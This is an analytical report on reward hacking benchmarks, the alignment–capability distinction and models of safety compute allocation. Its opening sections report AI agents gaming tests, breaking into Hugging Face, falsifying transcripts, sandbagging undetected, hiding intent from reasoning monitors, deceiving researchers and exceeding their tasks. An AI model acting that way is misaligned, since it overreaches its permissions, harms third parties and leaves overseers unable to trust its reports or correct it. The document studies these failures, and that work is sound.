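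*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted loopholes in text games such as Wordle. An agent could open a file containing the solution, exploit a bug in the game's code, or, in two-player games, read or alter its opponent's instructions. Across 12 models, the average hack rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

The rates behind these averages differed widely between loopholes. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited the bug in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but altered them in fewer than 6%. A lab that tested for only one loophole would have learned little about the others. Explicitly forbidding hacks made them less common but didn't eliminate them. In runs of ten Wordle games, models that had hacked once almost always did it again.

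The May 2026 revision of *EvilGenie*, which includes some of the newest models, such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, found no significant trend in reward hacking over time across developers. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, reward hacking fell as the models became more capable. On the other office-task benchmark, the exploit rate also fell, from 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0% for the later Sonnet 4.5.

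| Benchmark | Some of the models tested | What counts as a hack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SpecBench* | GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Any gap between visible and hidden pass rates | Smaller gaps in stronger models, larger gaps in longer programs |
| Thaman | o3, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | At least one logged shortcut in an attempt | 0% to 13.9% |
| *EvilGenie* | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | Copying in expected answers or tampering with tests | No overall trend, but a fall at Anthropic |
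| Roth and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast | Using a planted loophole at least once in three games | 8.5% to 28.5% |

The percentages in the last column aren't comparable because three games give an agent more chances to cheat than one task does, and definitions vary. In *EvilGenie*, an AI judge classed 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking, or 25.3% if rules of thumb count too. On its own tasks, Anthropic measured 5% for the same model with held-out tests and 14% with an automatic classifier.

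Small differences between models may also be noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### Hacking moves to harder tasks

A falling rate of reward hacking on a fixed set of problems doesn't mean that users will see less of it. *EvilGenie* raises the possibility that better models still hack as often, but on harder tasks than the benchmark contains.

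Several experiments make this plausible. Thaman wrote a harder version of each task that kept the same shortcuts but raised the typical honest solution from 12 steps to 23. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 0% to 1.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. The increase for Opus alone could be chance, but an increase in every model very probably isn't. Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and most models hacked more.

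The mismatch may be even worse on impossible tasks. Nine of the contest problems had faulty tests, some of which rejected correct answers. Codex copied in the expected answers on four of those nine, but on only one of the 145 sound problems.

Suppose a lab improves a model so that its hack rate falls from 4% to 1% on easy tasks and from 20% to 10% on hard ones. If hard tasks used to make up 10% of what customers gave it and now make up 80%, the overall rate rises from 5.6% to 8.2%. Any benchmark with a fixed mix of tasks would show an improvement, but the average customer would run into more cheating.

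### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began with very hard tasks. OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages through a weakness in their isolation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the hardest 22%.

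OpenAI first said, on 21 July, that the agents had broken in to obtain the benchmark's solutions. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* describes how that account changed a month later, when OpenAI and a team of outside investigators published their reports. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

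The agents already had the answers by then. Many of them had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, but within four hours they had found a method of producing the right answer to any task. The benchmark's paper led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, though OpenAI hadn't switched that check on. They spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face as part of that effort.

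This reward hacking took far more skill and persistence than using a table of ready-made outputs. It also complicates the finding that stricter environments reduce cheating, because stricter checks may stop most agents but push a very persistent one towards something worse, particularly if its task has no honest solution. One of the easiest precautions would be to remove impossible tasks. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes the report's estimate that 30–40% of the benchmark's target programs were impossible to exploit as intended, and calls for OpenAI and others to stop using the benchmark.

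None of the benchmarks above would have predicted the attack. OpenAI says the main model behind it was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available to customers, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. An audit before release wouldn't have covered the prototype either.

The investigation also showed how hard it is to review transcripts at this scale. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI models, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. One AI reviewer described an agent's act without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewer then suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the act was. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though only in tests that were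 easy to notice. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

OpenAI chose which period the investigators could study, and it could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions without telling readers. Their account of the motive is more convincing than OpenAI's first account because it rests on what many agents wrote while working. But agents can leave things out of their written reasoning, and the investigators couldn't run the prototype themselves to test their explanation.

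### The models of late 2026

OpenAI's own tests of its newer models had mixed results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing.

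The second finding makes the first harder to interpret. If a model misbehaves in a share $f$ of tasks and monitors catch a share $q$ of those cases, they flag $fq$ of all tasks. For example, if Sol misbehaved in 1% of tasks and monitors caught 80% of those cases, they flagged 0.8% of tasks. If they flagged 0.4% for Astra, it could be misbehaving half as often, or just as often with monitors catching only 40% of cases.

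The first explanation is more likely, because Astra also did better in tests of whether it respects access limits, and it evaded monitors mostly when testers had asked it to. Still, the number of flags alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model often went on cheating but stopped writing about it. Anyone who judged it by its written reasoning would have concluded that training was fixing the problem. Baker and colleagues advise against strong penalties on what a model writes in its reasoning, because the reasoning stops being a useful measure once developers train against it.

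In September 2026 OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the model hadn't followed instructions in internal tests, had tried to deceive researchers, and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. People had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

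The cancellation is good evidence that alignment can get worse from one version to the next, and that tests before release can catch it. It is weaker evidence of a trend, because OpenAI had also raised its alignment thresholds after the Hugging Face attack, according to its *Path to Astra*. It isn't clear whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than the models OpenAI had released that spring, or whether those models would also have failed the new tests. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use a model of this class, which closes part of the gap that let the July prototype through.

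### Frequency, severity and detection

Whether the mismatch is growing depends on which part one measures. On tasks of fixed difficulty, reward hacking has become less frequent in some model families, most clearly Anthropic's. But the worst known cases have become more severe. In 2025 the typical example was an agent that copied answers into its code, and in 2026 hundreds of agents broke into another company's servers. Detection has become harder in at least one respect, since newer models can reveal less in their written reasoning.

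A drop in how often models cheat can hide a rise in the damage they do. Suppose an older model cheats in 4% of 10,000 tasks and each case costs 100 dollars to put right, for a total of 40,000 dollars. A newer model cheats in 1% of its 10,000 tasks, but one of those cases is a break-in that costs 10 million dollars. Cheating has fallen by three quarters, but the damage is about 250 times as great. A benchmark with 275 attempts per model would have less than a 3% chance of including such a break-in.

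More testing of the same kind won't help much with events that rare. Developers can look for milder versions of the same behaviour, which are more common, such as agents probing the limits of their access. Axios reported in August that the UK AI Security Institute had found 19 unsanctioned actions in its tests of cyber skills, including attempts to create fake online identities (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Most came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the two models' counts means little without knowing how many tests each model took and how hard they were.

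METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. A rising number of logged incidents could reflect worse behaviour, better detection or more agents at work. To tell these apart, companies would also need to record how many tasks their agents attempted, how difficult those tasks were, and how many deliberately planted incidents their monitors caught.

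## Can alignment work be separated from capability work?

A lab can report more alignment work without changing any of its research. Suppose 6% of its compute goes to projects that serve only alignment, and another 10% goes to improving reward models, which serves both alignment and capability. The lab would report 6% for alignment if it counted the reward model work as capability work, and 16% if it counted it as alignment. It could therefore meet a promise to spend 15% on alignment by relabelling the reward model work.

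Limits on capability work depend on the same boundary between alignment and capability. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every such limit needs audited reports of how companies use their compute, even a limit that never mentions compute. Without these reports, a company that promised to wait before using a new model internally could break the promise on unmonitored chips. The boundary also affects the cost of committing to alignment. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model and finds that committing compute to safety early costs little unless the safety work also advances capability.

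### Judging research by its aim

Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024) started a long argument about where to draw the line between alignment and capability research. One commenter defined alignment research as research whose main goal is to make AI systems aligned, and capability research as research whose main goal is to make them more capable. The commenter mostly wanted to change what people work on, so that someone thinking about how to train a general AI system would instead ask whether such a system would be aligned and how to make that more likely.

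Researchers can apply this definition to themselves fairly easily, but it is a poor basis for a rule. Ngo replied with the example of a team that trains a frontier model so that alignment researchers can study it. He would bet that part of Anthropic's scaling team thinks this way. Their work counts as alignment when judged by its aim, so a limit based on aim would exempt some of the largest training runs, as long as the people running them sincerely had that aim.

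Interpretability poses the opposite problem. Ngo thinks Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, has done more for alignment than almost anyone, but he can't tell how much concern about alignment motivates Olah and how much curiosity about neural networks does. He also thinks curiosity has produced many of the great scientific breakthroughs, so funders who select for concern about AI risk may turn away the best people and teach the others to profess that concern. The commenter agreed that funders should judge a proposal by whether the research looks useful for alignment, which is already a judgement about its effect.

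### Judging research by its effect

Ngo objects to judging work by its effects mainly because nobody can predict them well. In scalable oversight, for example, researchers trained models to criticise other models' answers, and the critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless. A lab can use such critics to catch misbehaviour, or to clean its training data and build a stronger model. MIRI kept some of its work on agent foundations secret because it thought the work might advance capability.

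A recent interpretability method could serve both alignment and capability work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. This is useful for alignment because good behaviour in a recognised test is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. An engineer could presumably use the same kind of description to find out why a model fails at programming.

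Evaluations are even harder to classify by their effects. A test that catches agents hiding their cheating can give a lab reason to delay a release. Researchers may build a hard programming benchmark to warn about dangerous skills, but capability teams will use it as a target.

Even people who could predict the effects of research would disagree about which ones are good. Ngo points out that the harder you think alignment is, the more of today's research you will think is useless or harmful. For example, another commenter replied to his post that Olah's work is approximately irrelevant to alignment.

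Spillovers can also keep good alignment research from being published. In May 2026 Daniel Tan guessed that labs have a body of alignment science they can never publish because it is too close to their secrets about later training. If he is right, the published record understates how much alignment work labs do, and labs have to rediscover each other's unpublished findings.

### Judging research by its method

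Ngo would rather look at how researchers work. He favours two qualities. One is attention to the worst case, meaning rare failures, especially those a model expects nobody to detect. Most AI research tries to improve average performance instead. The other is a scientific approach that studies the cognition inside a model, which he calls cognitivist, as opposed to a behaviourist approach that studies only what the model does. He combines them in a grid:

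| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Ngo defines capability research as work near the top left and alignment research as work near the bottom right. RLHF is one step from scaling, which means training larger models on more data. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network, is one step from the alignment corner. Ngo doesn't place evaluations, but by his criteria a test that looks for rare, hidden cheating would belong near AI control, and a test that measures the average score on programming problems would belong near scaling.

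He also thinks most AI research is neither kind, because it improves performance in a narrow area and won't generalise far. Counting all of it as capability work makes alignment look more neglected than it is.

An outsider can judge a research plan's method more easily than its aim or effect, but method is a weak guide to usefulness. Agent foundations is in the alignment corner, and Silva found only a handful of papers on it a year. The commenter who wanted to judge by aim doubted that moving people from scalable oversight to agent foundations would help, and thought it might do harm. Ngo accepted that a field's place on the spectrum should also depend on how feasible the research is.

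Classifying research by its method and by its aim can even give opposite results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. This brought the team closer to alignment by aim, but arguably moved it further away on Ngo's grid, since it now cares less about understanding for its own sake.

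A later review of Ngo's post suggests replacing "worst case" with a distinction between fragile methods, which work if developers can recover from failures and fix each one as it appears, and robust methods, which are for cases where even one failure is unacceptable. This ties the definition to the dispute about whether developers get only one attempt. Someone can count RLHF as serious alignment work if they expect recoverable failures, but probably not if they expect a single decisive one.

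| Kind of work | By aim | By effect | By method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Alignment for some researchers, curiosity for others | Mostly alignment, with some spillover | Near the alignment end if mechanistic |
| RLHF | Alignment at first, often product quality now | Both | In between, close to scaling |
| Evaluations | Depends on the author | Depends on who uses the result | Depends on whether they look for rare failures |

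### Christiano's defence of RLHF

RLHF is the best test of these definitions because its early developers wanted to advance alignment and produced a method that every major chatbot maker uses. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that choice in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

He argues that researchers can't productively study harder alignment problems until they have built the basic solution. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took no interest in what would go wrong if it worked. Debate and other proposals for supervising stronger systems also involve training on expensive human feedback, and they build directly on RLHF. A model trained to please its overseers is also a good subject for studying how models mislead them.

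Christiano thinks this work sped up AI only slightly. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so he expects them to cause only a small part of its progress. He guesses that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He estimates his own effect at a few tenths of a percent, and thinks it brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days (0.3% of three years is about three days).

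He also argues that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang, in which people underestimated language models for longer and investment jumped once they learned what the models could do. He counts work on RLHF as alignment only if it addresses an important failure, for example by training a model to answer correctly when people can't judge the answers.

### The charge that RLHF sped up the race

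Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to around $10 billion of extra investment in capability research. He also doubted that others would have built RLHF soon, since no capability-focused lab had set up its own system for it apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

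Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to access and trained to converse, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected the public to notice by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also thought a model trained to imitate good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they compared numbers. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted this and estimated that such an increase would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. For the whole ChatGPT release, he guessed one to four weeks. Habryka thought the $10 billion was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment because more of it went directly to building general AI. That would raise the estimate of one or two weeks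 to between three and ten. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race far worse.

Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, good or bad. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters in most of science. But if his work only brought RLHF forward by a year, it was responsible for only a year's worth of both the benefit and the harm, so the fact that it came sooner can't show that the benefit was larger than the harm.

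### What could settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a controlled comparison of what RLHF adds to a product. A lab could train one copy of a base model with RLHF and another to imitate good dialogues, spend the same amount on each, and see which one customers would pay for.

OpenAI came close to this with two versions of GPT-3.5. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. However, commenters pointed out that the two may have had different training data. Both also learned from human ratings, so comparing them shows what reinforcement learning added but reveals little about the effect of human feedback as a whole.

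The summarisation experiment by Stiennon, Christiano and colleagues is a cleaner comparison. On that task, at least, human feedback improved results more than a tenfold increase in model size did, so RLHF very likely contributed something to commercial usefulness.

Habryka found another comparison in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for being hostile to users. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Habryka called the result economically unviable and took it as a sign of how much RLHF mattered. The inference is reasonable if the guess was right, but it relies on one product in its first weeks.

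The labs' old project plans and emails could largely answer whether others would soon have built RLHF. Christiano's example is John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Christiano thought that Schulman, who already specialised in reinforcement learning, would have done "this or something else equally good". Habryka replied that Schulman was motivated by safety and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercialisation. A better example would be a team with no interest in safety that was already building RLHF in 2021.

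The effect on investment is the hardest part to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without ChatGPT. Still, both men's central estimates were in weeks. If early RLHF saved alignment researchers more than a few weeks of work, it was probably worth doing, unless Habryka's worst case came true.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace arguments of this kind with measurement. They define the term as presenting capability gains as safety progress. They worry that if scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever a model gets more capable, a lab can train a bigger model and advertise it as safer.

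They worked in three steps:

- They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering mathematics, medicine, common sense and so on, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
- They found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, called the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. A model's position along it is its capability score, from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B down to −7.56 for a tiny Qwen model.
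- They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings agreed.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. With $n$ models and no ties, if $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety, the squared differences in rank add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120$, or 80%. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

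Here are some of the results, with every benchmark arranged so that a higher score means safer:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good conversation, as judged by a model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
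| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to unlock harmful behaviour | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The preference benchmarks, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, are the usual measures of what RLHF aims for. Capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average, so by this measure MT-Bench looks like another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied mostly track capability, and they recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

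Whether a property appears separate from capability can depend more on how researchers score it than on the property itself. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it also rewards being right. A measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

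### What a correlation can't show

A high correlation between capability and safety scores doesn't show that alignment work is worthless. Suppose a model's safety score is its capability plus the effect of alignment work, and the two vary independently. If alignment work causes three quarters as much spread between models as capability does, the correlation between safety score and capability is still 0.8. Capability would largely determine how models rank on safety, but a model with good alignment work would still be much safer than an equally capable model without it.

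A high correlation also doesn't show that alignment work adds capability, because rich labs may do more of both. To measure how much an alignment method adds to capability, researchers have to apply it to one model, leave an identical copy alone, and compare the two on safety and capability. Ren and colleagues make a similar point when they note that the Brier score can be a fair way to compare calibration methods on a single model. But they expect researchers to drop such careful comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, as happened in earlier work on robustness.

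"Safetywashing" is less convincing on scalable oversight. It classes this research as prone to safetywashing partly because scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, have a 77.7% correlation with capability. Oversight researchers use those questions to test whether a weaker judge can get true answers from a stronger model. The stronger model's own score is weak evidence of whether the judge can do that.

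A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a benchmark that measured nothing would also have one. With 26 models, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 39% in either direction. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low, so we can't distinguish the bias results from no relationship. The weapons knowledge benchmark is still linked to capability, because its strongly negative correlation means that more capable models tend to score worse. A lab could therefore improve its score on that benchmark by making its model less knowledgeable.

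Two comparisons of newer models, neither of which repeats the 2024 method, suggest that the answer still depends on the measure. In Kaplan's comparison of four Anthropic models, the ranking by strength of pretraining exactly matched the ranking by behaviour, though with four models this would happen by chance one time in 24. Thaman's results are more encouraging for alignment researchers, because models of similar ability cheated at very different rates.

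### A definition for compute limits

Regulators need a definition before researchers settle these questions. Westover and Sheffield wrote their November 2026 definition of "capabilities activities" for laws or voluntary agreements that limit how much compute companies use for them. They set three requirements for the definition. Restricting the activities must slow AI progress substantially. It must still do so when companies adjust or redescribe their work to escape the limit. Reasonable experts must also largely agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capability.

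The simplest definition that meets all three counts everything an AI company does as capability work. Westover and Sheffield make exceptions so that companies can spend the rest of their compute on safety and people outside the companies can keep their access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. The exempt categories include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If disputes became too common, regulators could drop either exemption.

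The categories are not claimed to reveal a project's true effect. Work that needs hardly any compute is of little concern, so the definition would not hinder a theorist who works at a whiteboard.

Dean and Larsen face the same problem in their compute plan. In the plan, capability work includes running experiments to improve algorithms, generating and filtering data, and training more capable models. They classify internal uses of a model, including evaluations, by whether the use has significant spillovers. So a test for hidden cheating could be exempt, but a coding benchmark that a team runs after every change to its training method would count as capability work. RLHF would almost certainly count too.

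Dean and Larsen's wording is loose. They define capability compute as compute with "any" positive effect on capability, but they allow exempt research to have "minimal" effects and require exempt internal use to avoid only "significant" ones. They say the exact definition matters little as long as nobody can use exempt compute to greatly advance capability. But they also list misclassified work among the loopholes that worry them most, and warn that work can be misclassified without deliberate deception.

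### The cost of counting too much

Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much as capability work than too little. If wrongly exempting a project does nine times as much damage as wrongly counting one, regulators should count any project with more than a 10% chance of being capability work. They would then wrongly count many harmless projects, including some useful alignment research.

The effect of a strict definition on safety research depends on how much alignment work also advances capabilities. In Dean and Larsen's example, a compute limit cuts capability research from 64% of a lab's compute to 19%, while research with minimal spillovers grows from 4% to 11%. Suppose the 64% includes mixed projects that also serve safety, and the lab cuts them in proportion. If mixed projects start at 6% of the lab's compute, they shrink to about 1.8%, but total safety work, including mixed projects,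 still rises from 10% to 12.8%. If they start at 15%, the total falls from 19% to 15.5%. Under these assumptions, a strict definition reduces safety research only if mixed projects start at more than about 10% of the lab's compute.

Nobody outside the labs knows whether they devote more or less than 10% of their research effort to alignment. Anthropic's 6% estimate leaves out work that combines alignment and capabilities, so publishing a second figure for that work would help a great deal.

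The total also doesn't show which research a strict limit on spillovers would reduce. Better reward models and scalable oversight are among the main ways to make proxy objectives less crude, but both have large spillovers into capabilities, so a strict limit would favour interpretability, control and theory instead. People who think RLHF mostly covers up misalignment would welcome that, while people who agree with Christiano would lose some of the work they consider most likely to succeed.

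Regulators could reduce the loss by giving mixed projects a small, separate allowance and having outside evaluators decide which projects qualify. A company could still use the allowance to advance capability, but a fixed cap on the allowance would limit how much.

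## What would extra alignment effort buy?

To decide how much alignment work to fund, a lab would need to know how much safer another thousand chips or another ten researchers would make its AI systems. Nobody has measured this. Economists have instead built models of the decision, and every model has to assume some link between safety effort and risk.

### The safety tax

The safety tax is the extra effort needed to make a system safe. If a lab can build a model with 100 units of work and needs another 20 to make it safe enough to use, the tax is 20%.

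This tax plausibly rises as AI becomes more capable, peaks at mild or moderate superintelligence, and then falls. A system about as capable as a person would struggle to build up power or run a rival AI lab in secret, so it has few ways to cause a permanent catastrophe. A moderately superintelligent system has many more. But by the time anyone can build a far stronger system, researchers will have had practice aligning its predecessors, and may know how to build systems that are safe by design and need little oversight.

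The attack on Hugging Face shows that the tax is already above zero, and a new kind of AI could make old alignment methods useless and raise it again. But if the tax broadly rises and then falls, a fixed share of effort is a poor target. Suppose the tax is 10% of a lab's work on early systems, 60% at the peak and 20% afterwards. A lab that always devotes a third of its work to alignment will do more than it needs to most of the time and far too little when the danger is greatest. Reaching 60% alone would also be very hard, because a rival that did no alignment work could overtake the lab.

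Some models reduce the choice to all or nothing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), governments either pause completely, with no risk, or race with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. This fairly describes some political decisions, but it can't show what one more unit of alignment effort achieves.

### One lab, three uses of compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a more detailed model in October 2026 and revised it in November. It follows one lab from the point where AI can automate coding to the point where AI outperforms top human experts. The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, and if it keeps the same shares, it reaches the second point in month 18.

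The pace of capability research varies with the square root of the compute it gets. Halving the research share therefore cuts the pace to $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 71%, of what it would have been at the same date and level of capability. The delay is smaller than this suggests, because the lab's compute keeps growing. With compute doubling every six months, its square root doubles every twelve, so by month 18 the full-speed lab has built up research capacity in proportion to $2^{18/12} - 1 = 1.83$. The slower lab needs the same total at 71% of the rate, so it finishes when

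$$2^{t/12} - 1 = 1.83\sqrt{2},$$

which gives $t = 22.1$ months. Without growth in compute, it would finish 7.5 months late instead of 4.1.

Catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control over AI. The danger at any moment is

$$\lambda = (h + k v)\,e^{-S}.$$

The term $h$ is the danger per month from using models at the current level, $k$ is the danger of each further step in capability, and $v$ is the pace of those steps. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the danger. With 5% of compute in safety research, $S$ grows by 0.086 a month, which cuts the danger by 79% by month 18. Half of that growth comes from what a lab learns by watching its own models, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half is proportional to the square root of the safety share, so quadrupling the share from 5% to 20% makes knowledge grow only 1.5 times as fast.

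### Taking the compute from customers or from research

If safety compute comes from customers, they get less service while they wait for new capabilities, but those capabilities arrive no later. Taking the compute from capability research instead slows progress. At the allocation where Gan compares the two, moving one percentage point of the lab's compute from capability research to safety delays completion by about three days.

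A delay gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new capability arrives, but it also means people live longer with each dangerous model. In the baseline, the benefit of the extra knowledge is more than five times the harm of the longer exposure, so taking a point from capability research reduces total danger 25% more than taking a point from customers.

Taking compute from capability research can also hurt customers more than taking it from them directly, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up once it is finished. The effect of the wait for chips depends on how many of them could serve customers. If all of them could, customers would end up with 95% of the lab's compute and would lose a lot by waiting. If the data centres were suitable only for training, customers would stay at 45% and lose much less. When customers'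 eventual share is above 63.5%, taking compute from them gains more safety per unit of service lost. Below that threshold, taking it from capability research gains more.

The threshold depends on how the lab already divides its compute. If capability research uses more than about 64%, slowing it to free compute for safety sacrifices less than serving customers less, however much service customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that such a lab should free compute for safety by slowing capability work. But the other 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%. The result also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, a rate Gan chose rather than estimated.

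### How far the risk falls

In the main case, customers give up service equal to about two months at the takeoff period's average level. If the lab spreads this sacrifice evenly, safety research gets 14.8% of compute throughout, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the lab instead puts more than a third of its compute into safety at the start and drops back to 5% halfway through the growth in capability, the probability falls to 51%. This second plan also lowers a starting risk of 25% to 14%. It works better because knowledge gained early reduces risk through the rest of the takeoff, and because customers lose less when the lab diverts compute early, when there is less of it and the models running on it are weaker.

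All these figures follow from assumed risks. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%. Other assumptions give other results:

| Assumed risk at full speed | Assumed risk after a 12-month pause | Modelled risk with early safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30% | 43% |
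| 75% | 40% | 51% |
| 75% | 50% | 58% |
| 25% | 10% | 14% |
| 10% | 4% | 5% |

The model is useful for comparing ways of spending the same effort, but this table gives no evidence that safety research works. The model assumes that the danger ends when the lab reaches its endpoint. In a case where the danger continues, a fixed plan with the same sacrifice from customers leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

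Returns diminish quickly. A sacrifice three times as large lowers the risk from 51% to 36%, but doubling that sacrifice lowers the risk only to 30%. With the even plan, I calculate that the next percentage point of compute would cut the probability of catastrophe by about 1.4 points. The length of the takeoff matters at least as much as the share of compute. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 and still carries a 75% risk at full speed, early safety research lowers the risk to 25%.

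### When rivals respond

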